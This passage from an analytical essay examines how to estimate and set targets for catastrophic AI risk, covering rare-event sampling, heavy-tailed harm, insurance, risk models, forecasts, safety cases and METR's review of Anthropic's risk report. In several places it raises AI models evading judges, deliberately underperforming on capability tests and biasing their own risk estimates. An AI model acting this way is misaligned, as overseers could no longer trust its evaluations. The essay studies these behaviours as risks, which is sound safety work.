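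Researchers can combine the methods by using importance sampling for each query and then extrapolating to new queries. Angell and colleagues tried this on 7,725 reworded requests and found that 30% of them were enough to predict the worst cases in the remaining 70% quite well. This was an easy test, because the predicted set was little more than twice the size of the original and contained rewordings of the same requests. If a developer used only its own staff's queries, its predictions could be excellent for staff but still poor for the public.

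All these methods also need a judge, usually another AI model, to decide which outputs count as failures. As with the grader of real conversations, its false alarms can easily outnumber the real failures when failures are rare. Importance sampling helps somewhat, because a harmless output that the original model often produces will usually have a large weight. A person could read the few flagged outputs with the largest weights and remove any false alarms.

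More samples don't help with failures that the judge never detects. Angell and colleagues note that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could behave harmfully in ways that evade detection by the judge.

People may also change their minds about what counts as a failure. Liu and colleagues reused old samples after lowering the score above which a story counted as toxic. Angell and colleagues' method underestimated the probability by 58%, because its proposal had concentrated on the most toxic stories. The ensemble method's estimate was within 15%. A developer that expects its definition of harm to change might therefore accept smaller savings to get samples it can reuse.

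### From an output to a catastrophe

The earlier illustrative budget was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ failures per interaction, assuming that one safeguard failure in a million leads to catastrophe. Yang and colleagues have checked estimates of probabilities down to about 10⁻⁹, which is about four times that budget. Failure probabilities of roughly this size can therefore be estimated, at least for simple events in small language models.

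But these methods estimate how often a specified output occurs under a specified distribution of queries, not how often that output leads to a catastrophe. The latter depends on factors such as whether the person who receives dangerous instructions can follow them and whether anybody stops the attack in time. A model doesn't assign computable probabilities to those events.

Importance sampling could estimate the probability of some consequences of an agent's actions. If the original and altered agents act in the same test environment, the environment's probabilities cancel out of the weights, so the researcher doesn't have to know them. But the researcher still has to run the environment many times, which is possible for a simulated company network but not for the whole world. The researcher also has to define the failure in advance, so the estimate omits kinds of failure nobody has thought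 of.

Length may be another obstacle, because the weight of an output is a product over all its tokens. If a proposal makes each token in a failing output 1% less likely than the original model does, the weight is 1.6 after 50 tokens and about 10⁴³ after 10,000. In practice, the differences would partly cancel out, and researchers can limit them by altering the model for only part of the output. Yang and colleagues also found large savings at every length they tried, but their longest outputs had 50 tokens. A frontier model working as an agent can write many thousands.

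Most of these methods also require access to a model's weights or activations. Developers could apply them to their own frontier models, but outsiders would need special access to check the results.

### What would settle how far these methods reach

Researchers could repeat Yang and colleagues' token tests on a frontier model with outputs of thousands of tokens. Obtaining the reference values would take fairly little compute, since one ordinary run provides information about every token in the vocabulary. If the errors stayed within a factor of ten as outputs got longer, length would not be a serious obstacle to estimating the probability of simple events.

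Checking whether an estimator misses routes to failure requires a tougher test. One team could build a harmless stand-in for a failure into a model, triggered by an unusual choice of words early in the output, and set its probability at, say, 1 in 100 million. A second team, told what counts as the failure but not what triggers it, would estimate that probability. Repeating the test with different hidden routes would show how often an estimator misses most of the probability without warning. The teams could also compare extrapolation, importance sampling and splitting on the same models to see whether estimates are more likely to be right when the methods agree.

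Finally, a developer could compare its predictions with the failures it counts after release. OpenAI has done this, but the developer would do it for minor misbehaviour expected only once in 10 million conversations. The next 10 billion conversations should contain about a thousand cases. If such predictions were usually within a factor of ten, and the second team rarely missed the hidden routes, a developer could reasonably use these methods to check a failure budget for outputs it knows how to define. If the second team often missed them, a low estimate might mean only that the search was in the wrong place.

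## Whether a failure probability says enough when harm is heavy-tailed

Even a perfectly accurate failure probability doesn't measure how much harm a failure does. Stress-strength interference treats a part as either broken or intact. That is usually enough for a cable, because one break tends to do about as much harm as another, but AI failures could range from a leaked password to a pandemic.

Suppose two AI models each have a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a failure that kills at least 50 people. Every failure of the first model kills exactly 50. For the second model, 99 in 100 failures kill 50 and the other kills a million. The expected death toll is 0.005 per year for the first model and about 1 per year for the second, or about 200 times as many. A regulator who looked only at failure probabilities would treat the two models alike.

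Structural engineers have a milder version of this problem. Broccardo and Royset, in *Beyond the Design Point*, give an example of two loads on the same kind of part, each giving it a failure probability of 2.45 in 10,000. One load has a heavier tail, so when it exceeds the part's strength, it usually does so by a larger margin. They also point out that a structure that gives way visibly and gradually is preferable to one that snaps, even if both fail equally often.

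### Power laws

Many heavy-tailed losses roughly follow a power law. If the smallest loss is $m$, the probability that a loss $L$ exceeds some larger amount $x$ is

$$P(L > x) = \left(\frac{m}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is the exponent. A tenfold increase in $x$ always divides the probability by the same number, $10^\alpha$, so a smaller exponent means a heavier tail. (In extreme value theory, $\alpha$ is one divided by the shape parameter ξ.) The mean loss is $\alpha m/(\alpha - 1)$ if $\alpha$ is above 1. The table takes the smallest loss as 1, which could stand for a million dollars.

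| Exponent | Mean loss | Loss that 1 in 1,000 exceeds | Share of the mean from still larger losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 10 | 1% |
| 2 | 2 | 32 | 3% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 100 | 10% |
| 1.1 | 11 | 530 | 53% |
| 1 or less | Infinite | 1,000 or more | – |

With an exponent of 1.1, the largest of 1,000 losses is typically about 530, but losses above that size contribute about 53% of the mean. An insurer who averages 1,000 recorded losses would therefore usually underestimate the mean, as would happen with roughly nine in ten such records. A typical record averages about 6, while the true mean is 11. The remaining one in ten records contains a huge loss and may overstate the mean.

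If the exponent is 1 or less, the mean is infinite. The average of the recorded losses never settles, because an occasional new loss is large enough to raise it substantially.

### What a cap on losses changes

Real losses can't be infinite, since no disaster can kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, examined what this limit implies for wars. From 565 conflicts over the past 2,000 years, each with more than 3,000 deaths, they estimated ξ at about 1.5, a tail exponent of about 0.67. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), which also covers war deaths, puts the exponent between 0.4 and 0.7. Taken literally, an exponent below 1 would make the mean death toll of a war infinite.

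To take the cap into account, Cirillo and Taleb replaced each death toll $Y$ with

$$Z = A - H\log\left(\frac{H - Y}{H - A}\right)$$

where $A$ is the smallest death toll in the analysis and $H$ is the world's population, then 7.2 billion. $Z$ is almost the same as $Y$ for every war so far, but it goes to infinity as $Y$ approaches the whole population. They fitted a heavy-tailed curve to $Z$ and converted the result back into deaths. For wars that killed at least 145,000 people, after scaling to the modern population, the average in the historical record was 17.7 million deaths. Their estimate of the true average was 36.9 million, about twice as high.

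The result is fairly robust to errors in the data. When up to a tenth of the larger conflicts were randomly removed, ξ stayed above 1 more than 99% of the time. But no war in the data killed more than 19% of the world's population, so the curve beyond that point is extrapolated.

A simpler calculation shows when the cap matters. Suppose every disaster kills at least 1,000 people, and any disaster that would kill more people than the cap allows kills exactly the capped number instead.

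| Exponent | Mean deaths with no cap | Cap of 8 billion | Cap of 80 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 11,000 | 9,000 | 7,800 |
| 0.67 | Infinite | 600,000 | 130,000 |

With the lower exponent, the cap makes the mean finite, but the mean still depends on events nobody has seen. Under the 8 billion cap, about 90% of the mean comes from disasters larger than the worst in a typical sample of 1,000. One disaster in 40,000 kills everybody, and these disasters account for a third of the mean.

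A quiet period is also weak evidence of safety when the largest events are rare. Cirillo and Taleb found that wars with at least 5 million deaths were 93 years apart on average and that the gaps varied widely, so they gave little weight to six decades without such a war.

### The dismal theorem

Heavy tails can also upset the economic case for a decision. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed how with an argument he called the dismal theorem:

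1. Nobody knows the parameters of the distribution of future damage, and past data contain few extreme events to learn from.
2. Averaging over the uncertain parameters makes the tail heavier, as it did in the earlier estimate from 20 stress measurements.
3. People value an extra dollar more when they are poorer. In standard economic models, that value grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.
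4. If it grows fast enough relative to the fall in probability, the expected value of an extra dollar in the future is infinite. Society should then give up almost everything today to make the future slightly safer.

Weitzman didn't think society should do this. He made the answer finite by assuming a limit on how much people would pay to avoid the end of civilisation, but the answer then depended heavily on that limit.

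Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. One is that zero consumption is infinitely bad, which would imply that society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000. Another is that damage has no upper limit. Nordhaus used ice-core records covering 400,000 years to argue that doubling carbon dioxide would probably warm the planet by at most about 12°C.

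Nordhaus also tested whether economic disasters have a heavy enough tail for the theorem to apply. In a simplified version, the expected value of an extra dollar is infinite only if risk aversion is at least the power-law exponent plus one. A risk aversion of 2 means halving people's consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable to them. He estimated an exponent of about 4.2 for disasters in general and 2.4 for the very worst, using falls in output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. With an exponent of 3, risk aversion would have to be at least 4, which he considered higher than people normally show.

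This is decent evidence about national disasters, but a devastated country can usually still trade with others and receive aid. Harm from global catastrophes might have a much heavier tail, and there is no sample of such catastrophes.

Weitzman (2011) replied to critics in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that "infinity is a side show" and that the real problem is that the conclusion depends on how the analyst cuts off the tail. He fitted a power law and a normal curve to the same two estimates of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. Both gave a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C of warming, but the power law gave a 1.4% chance of at least 10°C, while the normal curve gave 7 in 10 million. He argued that somebody who thought the two curves equally plausible should lean towards the power law, because wrongly ignoring the tail would do much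 more harm than wrongly allowing for it.

Dethier, in *Methodologies of Uncertainty*, thinks Weitzman and Nordhaus disagree less about the evidence than about which possibilities to count. Both accept that nobody knows how unlikely the worst outcomes are. Weitzman takes this uncertainty as a reason to include those outcomes in the calculation, while Nordhaus has taken it as a reason to leave them out. More data wouldn't directly settle the disagreement, since the choice is partly practical and ethical.

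For AI, I find Weitzman's point about cut-offs more important, because AI has no equivalent of the ice cores to limit estimates of the damage. But Nordhaus is right that a heavy tail matters to a decision only if the decision changes the tail. He suggests a useful check, which he illustrates with planners deciding how far from an earthquake fault to build. They first count only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance per year, then those with at least a 0.1% chance, and so on. If the distance stops changing, they can ignore the remaining tail, but if it keeps growing, there is no stable answer. An AI developer could check its release decision the same way, by including less and less likely catastrophes and seeing whether the decision changes.

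### Are harms from AI heavy-tailed?

No record of AI losses is good enough to estimate the tail exponent, so the evidence for a heavy tail is indirect. According to EconoFact, insurers are often not confident that they can cover large AI losses, partly because they lack reliable data on incidents.

There are good reasons to take a heavy tail seriously, and the best come from the ways AI might do harm. If a model helped to start or escalate a war, the death toll might resemble those of other wars, which are extremely heavy-tailed. Cyberattacks can spread through shared software, and one flaw in a widely used model could affect millions of users at once. None of this shows how often AI would cause such events or whether the tail exponent would be the same.

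*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) presents a theoretical model in which some property of an AI system, such as its computing power or the intensity of attacks on it, varies randomly. The loss is zero until that property crosses a critical threshold, at which point the system jumps to a new state and the loss can become very large. Perrier concludes that the losses approximately follow a power law under certain conditions.

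The heavy tail comes from those conditions, though. In the paper's main example, the new state grows with the square root of the distance past the threshold. If the loss is the square of the state, it is proportional to that distance. Exponentially distributed distances then give exponentially distributed losses, which have a thin tail. The losses would be heavy-tailed only if the distances were. The proof also assumes that the state becomes infinite just past the threshold, but in this example it is close to zero there. Perrier uses no data on AI losses and does not specify what the varying property would be in a real system.

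A thin tail would be just as much an assumption, and for models that could contribute to mass killing, wrongly assuming a thin tail is more dangerous than wrongly assuming a heavy one.

### Targets for different amounts of harm

A regulator can replace the single failure probability with a frequency-severity curve, which gives, for each size of disaster, the yearly probability of one at least that large. The regulator still sets probability targets, but one for each size. For example, the regulator might limit the yearly probability of a disaster that kills at least $x$ people to $0.01/x$, for $x \geq 100$.

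| Deaths | Highest acceptable probability per year |
|---|---|
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 or more | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 million or more | 1 in 100 million |
| 8 billion | 1 in 800 billion |

The second model in the opening example has a 1 in a million chance per year of killing a million people, so it would exceed the limit a hundredfold. Under this rule, each tenfold range of death tolls can add the same amount to the expected number of deaths, about 0.023 per year. A regulator especially worried about the largest disasters could make the limit fall faster, for instance with the square of the death toll.

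It might be simpler to set separate targets for a few severity classes, much as nuclear regulators set stricter figures for accidents that kill many people. Each class has its own yes-or-no definition of failure, so stress-strength interference applies again. But the highest class has no upper limit. With an exponent of 1.1 and no cap, disasters above any given size are on average 11 times that size, so those in a class for a million deaths or more would kill 11 million people on average. The probabilities also become harder to check as the harm increases. Confirming a probability of 1 in 100 million per year by counting failures would take 300 million years without one.

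Broccardo and Royset use the buffered failure probability, a single number that reflects both probability and severity. To calculate it for harm, an analyst starts with the worst outcomes and adds milder ones until their average harm falls to the acceptable limit. The buffered failure probability is the total probability of the outcomes included. It is never lower than the ordinary failure probability, and it is higher when the tail is heavier.

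The buffered probability counts outcomes that fall somewhat short of failure as well as failures, so a target set on it has a built-in margin. A buffered probability of 1 in 10,000 requires an ordinary failure probability of at most about 1 in 26,000 for a normal distribution, and 1 in 140,000 for a power law with an exponent of 1.1. The measure breaks down for a power law with an exponent of 1 or less and no cap, because the average of the worst outcomes is always infinite.

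### Limiting the greatest possible loss

A developer could instead try to limit how bad a failure can be. It might keep a model away from the controls of power stations, release it to a small number of users at first, or leave out the knowledge needed to make biological weapons. If the greatest possible loss is well below the most society could recover from, the gap is a safety margin, which helps even if the developer has badly underestimated the failure probability.

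In the earlier table, lowering the cap from 8 billion deaths to 80 million cut the expected death toll by nearly 80% with an exponent of 0.67, but by only 13% with an exponent of 1.1. These reductions are a poor measure of the benefit, because the lower cap rules out extinction in both cases.

It is hard to show that the limit is real. A fuse limits the current in a circuit whatever goes wrong elsewhere. But a restriction on a model's users may fail if the model is stolen, and a developer can't be sure that a general-purpose model lacks some dangerous ability.

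A limit on what anyone pays for an AI disaster doesn't limit how many people the disaster could kill. Trout (2024) proposes that governments cover AI disasters in return for fees based on each developer's risk, but acknowledges that no government could pay for an existential catastrophe. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, on which developers with worse safety practices would pay investors a higher return. Either scheme could still reward caution.

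### Pricing disasters that haven't happened

American insurers already estimate losses from disasters with no precedent. Under a programme set up after the September 2001 attacks, the Treasury describes an imaginary terrorist attack each year and asks insurers what it would cost. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes doing the same for AI.

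The 2026 terrorism exercise combines a cargo plane crashing into data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. It specifies the crash site and how soon the cloud service recovers. Most insurers have to take part, and at least 90% of the relevant companies respond. In one modelled attack on nuclear power plants, losses exceeded $240 billion. The whole terrorism programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year.

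Carpenter and colleagues admit that an AI disaster could be much larger than the disasters insurers already study and could set off others, but they argue that its effects might still be similar. They add that people also thought terrorism was uninsurable in 2001. They expect insurers' discipline to calm exaggerated fears as well as draw attention to neglected risks. But that discipline normally comes from having money at stake, and an insurer that sells no cover for AI catastrophes loses nothing if its estimate is wrong.

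The terrorism exercise mainly estimates the losses from an attack rather than its probability. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) sets out a version for AI in which underwriters would estimate both. An analyst then multiplies each scenario's yearly probability by its average loss and adds up the results. These illustrative figures show the calculation.

| Scenario | Probability per year | Loss | Expected loss per year |
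|---|---|---|---|
| Large cyberattack | 1 in 100 | $10 billion | $100 million |
| Attack on nuclear plants | 1 in 1,000 | $240 billion | $240 million |
| Global pandemic | 1 in 100,000 | $50 trillion | $500 million |

The pandemic accounts for 60% of the total, and its probability is likely the hardest to estimate. If the true probability were ten times the estimate, the total would rise from $840 million to over $5 billion.

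*Dark Speculation* assumes a finite mean loss, which excludes an uncapped power law with an exponent of 1 or less. It also assumes that the underwriters' errors average zero, though it acknowledges that no one can check an estimate for a disaster that hasn't happened. The total leaves out disasters nobody has imagined, and an analyst who has priced many scenarios may become too confident that few remain.

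Insurance pricing could supply some of the numbers for a frequency-severity curve, though it is neither a margin nor a probability target. It would probably work best for disasters costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, where insurers have comparable events to learn from. For a disaster that could kill a large share of humanity, a developer would have more reason to rely on limiting the greatest possible loss or not releasing the model.

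## Whether risk models and expert judgement can supply the missing probabilities

Nuclear engineers estimate how often reactors will melt down by breaking the accident into steps that are common enough to measure, then combining the probabilities of the steps. AI researchers have started to do the same for AI catastrophes. Others ask experts, or AI models, for the probability directly. Both approaches can produce a number to compare with a target, but published forecasts of an AI catastrophe imply yearly risks that differ by a factor of about 100.

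### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows what could happen next. Suppose a large cooling pipe in a reactor breaks once in 1,000 years. The emergency cooling then fails 1 time in 100, and when it does, radiation escapes from the containment building 1 time in 10. Multiplying along this branch gives a release once in a million years.

A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its causes, and could supply the 1 in 100 for the emergency cooling. Suppose the system has two pumps and needs only one. If each pump fails 5% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail 0.25% of the time. An AND gate joins the two pump failures, because both must occur to stop the cooling. A loss of electrical power, with a probability of 0.75%, would also stop it. An OR gate joins the power loss to the double pump failure, because either is enough.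 The total probability that the cooling fails is about 1%.

According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the first large-scale use of both methods was a reactor safety study that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The methods can greatly reduce the data needed. Confirming a rate of one release in a million years by counting would take 3 million reactor-years without a release, but about 300 successful tests would confirm that the cooling fails at most 1% of the time.

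Multiplying gives the wrong probability if the tree leaves out a connection between steps. If one pipe break in ten results from an earthquake that also cuts the power, the cooling fails after about 11% of breaks instead of 1%. Releases are then about 11 times as likely as the engineers calculated, even though they measured the pumps' failure rate exactly.

Jackson and colleagues point out that these methods also assume engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail, which is much harder for a general-purpose AI model. Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues proposed an adaptation in 2025. Assessors examine a system's capabilities, its knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace paths forward from these features to possible harms, and backward from harms to the features that would make them possible. They consider what could go wrong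 because the system is competent as well as because it is incompetent. They then assign each risk to a band instead of a precise probability, and write down their assumptions. This sensibly avoids false precision, but a band would have to be fairly narrow to show whether a model meets a target of 1 in 10,000.

### From a hacking test to a damage estimate

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has gone further towards producing numerical estimates. In 2025, Malcolm Murray and colleagues at SaferAI published a method for estimating how much damage an AI model would add, together with a set of risk models for cyberattacks. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, analysts choose a scenario and use historical data to estimate the damage without AI. Experts then look at the AI model's scores on Cybench and BountyBench, two common tests of hacking ability, and judge how a model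 with such scores would change each part of the estimate.

The table follows this structure for a criminal attack on a company's network. The figures are only illustrative.

| | Without the AI model | With the AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attacks per group per year | 10 | 15 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 30% | 40% |
| Chance of then spreading through it | 50% | 60% |
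| Chance of then avoiding detection | 40% | 50% |
| Chance of then doing the damage | 50% | 50% |
| Damage per successful attack | $5 million | $5 million |
| Expected damage per year | $150 million | $540 million |

No row rises by more than half, but expected damage rises 3.6-fold because the increases multiply. In SaferAI's own models, AI increased the risk from every type of attack they covered. In some scenarios it did so by giving attackers new abilities, and in others mainly by letting them attack more often or letting less skilled people take part.

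The weakest step in the method is converting a test score into a change in a percentage. Nobody has measured how a given score on Cybench affects a criminal's chance of avoiding detection, so the experts must guess. SaferAI accounts for this by fitting a probability distribution to the experts' answers for each parameter. It then repeatedly draws a value for every parameter and calculates the damage, which produces a range of results.

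That range can be much too narrow if the errors are related. Suppose the estimate for each of the four steps is typically off by a factor of 1.5. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the estimated chance of completing all four steps is typically off by a factor of 2.3, compared with 5 if the errors all go in the same direction. Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models assume independence, and that this is rarely justified, since an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Modelling the connections is also difficult, because ten parameters have 45 pairs.

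### What the workshop settled and what it left open

Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The participants broadly agreed that existing tests of AI models are not enough to estimate risk, and that developers need tests designed for particular scenarios. They generally agreed that analysts should update a risk model when the evidence changes, such as when a much more capable AI model comes out, and not just on fixed dates.

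There was growing agreement that the field needs several risk models instead of one. Climate scientists and epidemiologists already combine models with different assumptions. If the models give similar results, people can be more confident in those results, and if the results differ, the differences show which assumptions matter. But the results could also be similar because all the models leave out the same scenario.

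The workshop participants did not settle which type of risk model suits which risk. Krystal Jackson and other colleagues had earlier proposed using a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability table for each variable. It can represent connections that SaferAI's approach might miss, and it gives the probability that a threat crosses a threshold. But the tables grow quickly as causes are added, and a variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 rows. The basic version also can't represent feedback, such as attackers responding to a new defence. The participants also left open how detailed a risk model should be, and many doubted that extra detail is worthwhile when the data is so poor.

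Two of the unsolved problems matter most for a probability target. The first is that any set of scenarios is incomplete, so the total is probably a lower bound on the risk. If that bound is above the target, the AI model fails, but if it is below, the model may still fail. A developer who wants to release a model needs an upper bound, which this method doesn't provide.

Risk models are also hard to validate. Actuaries can check a flood model against records of floods, but the catastrophes that AI risk models are meant to help prevent have never happened. Analysts can still vary each input to see how much the answer changes, and they can compare individual steps with experiments, such as studies that measure how much an AI model helps novice hackers. These checks can reveal a bad risk model but can't show that the final probability is right.

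### Asking for the probability directly

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes a dashboard, launched in September 2026, that shows forecasts by AI models. The models estimate the probability of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, with AI as the proximate cause. The main forecast is the median of four leading models' estimates. On 10 September, it was 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. For 2050, the individual models' estimates ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

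The institute also asked a panel of human experts a similar question in May and June 2026. They gave 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

Some people at AI companies give much higher figures. The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, adds that Hubinger considers current risks low and that the figure applies if there are no proper safeguards. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes a 25% estimate for human extinction within the next few decades to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

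These forecasts cover different periods, so it helps to convert them into an average probability per year.

| Forecast | Event | Approximate average per year |
|---|---|---|
| AI models, next 12 months | At least 10% of people die | 1 in 10,000 |
| Experts, by 2030 | At least 10% of people die | 1 in 1,500 |
| AI models, by 2030 | At least 10% of people die | 1 in 900 |
| Experts, by 2050 | At least 10% of people die | 1 in 1,200 |
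| AI models, by 2050 | At least 10% of people die | 1 in 400 |
| Hubinger, next decade | Everyone dies | More than 1 in 100 |

The estimates disagree more than the last column shows. Killing everyone should be less likely than killing a tenth of humanity, yet Hubinger's figure is the highest. Part of the gap may come from the different assumption about safeguards.

### What the spread means for a target

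Suppose a regulator sets a target of 1 in 10,000 per year for each developer, and ten developers contribute equally to the risk. The experts' forecast for 2030 implies a risk of about 1 in 15,000 per year from each developer, which meets the target. Hubinger's figure implies at least 1 in 1,000, ten times the target, so the regulator could determine whether developers pass by choosing which estimate to use.

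The forecasts also don't concern quite the right event. A target for catastrophes that kill thousands of people would have to cover many events too small to count in these forecasts, so the comparison makes the developers look better than it should. The forecasts also cover AI worldwide, so they are little help in deciding whether to release a particular model. A conditional forecast on the dashboard is slightly more relevant to that decision. When each AI model assumed that capabilities would advance faster over the next six months than it had predicted, the forecast probability of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42.

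Taking the median doesn't resolve disagreement among forecasters. Suppose nine of ten equally credible forecasters put the risk at 1 in 100,000 per year and the other puts it at 1 in 100. The median is 1 in 100,000, but the average is about 1 in 1,000, nearly all of it from the one high estimate. If the regulator thinks each forecaster is equally likely to be right, the average is the better estimate of the risk. To conclude that a target of 1 in 10,000 per year is met, the regulator would need a good reason to give the pessimist less than a 1% chance of being right.

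### When the calculation is wrong

The same arithmetic applies to a single risk calculation that might contain a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this argument about very unlikely disasters, using the fear that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth as an example. Let $X$ be the catastrophe and $A$ mean that the argument behind the calculation is sound. Then

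$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \neg A)\,P(\neg A)$$

Suppose a calculation gives a risk of one in a billion, but has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, and the risk is one in a hundred if it is wrong. The possibility that the calculation is right contributes about one in a billion to the overall risk. The possibility that it is wrong contributes 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. The overall risk is therefore about 10,000 times the calculated one. Halving the chance of a mistake would roughly halve the overall risk, but refining the calculation until it gives one in a trillion would barely change it.

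Hansson's objection that the allowance for mistakes can itself be wrong still applies, but the formula shows how reliable a calculation must be to support a given target. If the calculated risk is negligible, the chance that the calculation is wrong can be at most the target divided by the risk we would face if it were wrong. For a target of 1 in 10,000 per year, this gives the following limits.

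| Yearly risk if the calculation is wrong | Highest acceptable chance that it is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,500 | 15% |
| 1 in 10,000 or less | Any |

The argument is much less damaging to a target of 1 in 10,000 than to one of one in a billion. To meet the 1 in 10,000 target, someone who would fall back on the experts' rate of about 1 in 1,500 if the calculation proved worthless needs to be only 85% sure that it is sound, while someone who would then expect a risk of 1 in 100 needs to be 99% sure. The direct forecasts therefore matter even to a developer with a detailed risk model, because they suggest how high the risk might be if that model is wrong. Their figure may be too low, though, since discovering a serious mistake in the safety argument would be a reason to think that this AI model is more dangerous than most.

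### How confident a safety case can be

Research on safety cases gives some idea of how hard 99% would be to reach. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines an argument that an AI model isn't capable enough to pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. One small fragment of the argument has seven components, all of which must be true. To be 95% confident in the fragment's conclusion, a developer would have to be 99.3% confident in each component. Being 95% confident in each would give only about 70% confidence overall.

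Barrett and colleagues found the same requirement whether they multiplied the confidence levels or added up the doubts. A complete safety case has many more components. If it had 70, each would need to be about 99.93% certain for the conclusion to be 95% certain. They expect developers to find such levels very hard to reach, especially for components that involve predictions.

Even 95% confidence in the safety case might be too low. If the yearly risk is 1 in 100 when the safety case is wrong, a 5% chance that it is wrong contributes 5 in 10,000, five times the target. A developer can reduce the doubt by claiming, for instance, that the model's help would probably cause less than $1 billion of damage, instead of claiming that the model poses no risk, but this weaker claim permits more harm.

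Separate arguments for the same conclusion would help more. If two independent arguments are each 80% likely to be sound, the chance that both are unsound is 4%, slightly lower than the chance that the seven-part argument fails with 99.3% confidence in every part. Barrett and colleagues mention this possibility but do not test it. But as with layered safeguards, two arguments that rely on the same capability tests would fail together if the AI model had deliberately done badly on those tests.

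Somebody also has to supply the confidence level for each component. Barrett and colleagues used a panel made up entirely of AI models and a version of the Delphi method, in which panel members give estimates, consider each other's reasoning and revise their answers. Other people can repeat the procedure and read the reasoning, which is harder with a company's private judgement. But a repeatable estimate can still be wrong, and Jackson and colleagues warn that it is circular to use AI models to estimate the risk from similar AI models. A capable enough model might also bias its answers on purpose. Barrett and colleagues recommend that people outside the company look for flaws in the safety case.

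### Ranking risks without trusting the totals

Supporters of risk models can fairly reply that a rough estimate may be useful even if its total is wrong. Two models could disagree about the damage per year and still agree about which safeguard would reduce it most.

A risk model can rank safety measures correctly even if all its probabilities are wrong by the same factor, but the ranking may be wrong if the error affects only some causes. In the reactor example, power failures caused three quarters of the cooling failures and pump failures caused one quarter, so a backup generator could prevent up to three times as many failures as a third pump. The generator would still rank first if both probabilities were twice as high. The third pump would rank first if the engineers had underestimated only the pump failures, by more than a factor of three.

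For AI, this is a good reason to build the risk models now. A developer could learn that better detection of attacks would reduce risk more than another filter, or that the whole estimate depends on one number nobody has measured. Jackson and colleagues also think the process is valuable before anyone adds numbers, because people have to state their assumptions. But knowing which safeguard is best doesn't show whether the AI model is safe enough to release with it.

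### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models up to 15 July. It expresses likelihoods in words instead of numbers. The report describes severe, hidden misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere as "very unlikely", and says that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as low, up from very low in February.

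Converting the words into numbers shows how imprecise they are. If "very unlikely" means 5% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, there is a 2% chance that a model has this kind of misalignment and the safeguards would not stop it. To meet a target of 1 in 10,000, such a model must have at most a 1 in 200 chance of both trying to cause a catastrophe and being capable of it. If "very unlikely" means 1%, the limit is 1 in 40.

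METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training would prevent one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

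They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This is perhaps the most serious criticism, because a reassuring result is weak evidence of safety if a dangerous model would probably have received it too. Suppose the methods rate 95% of safe models and 80% of dangerous ones as "low" risk. A "low" rating then raises the odds that a model is safe by less than a fifth.

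Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but did neither. Their reason for agreeing with Anthropic gets weaker as models become more capable.

METR's reviews of a different risk, that AI will automate research and development, followed a similar pattern. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's February report that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 but thought the report's evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It was reassured by its own tests of the model and by the lack of any public report that the model had automated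 an important field.

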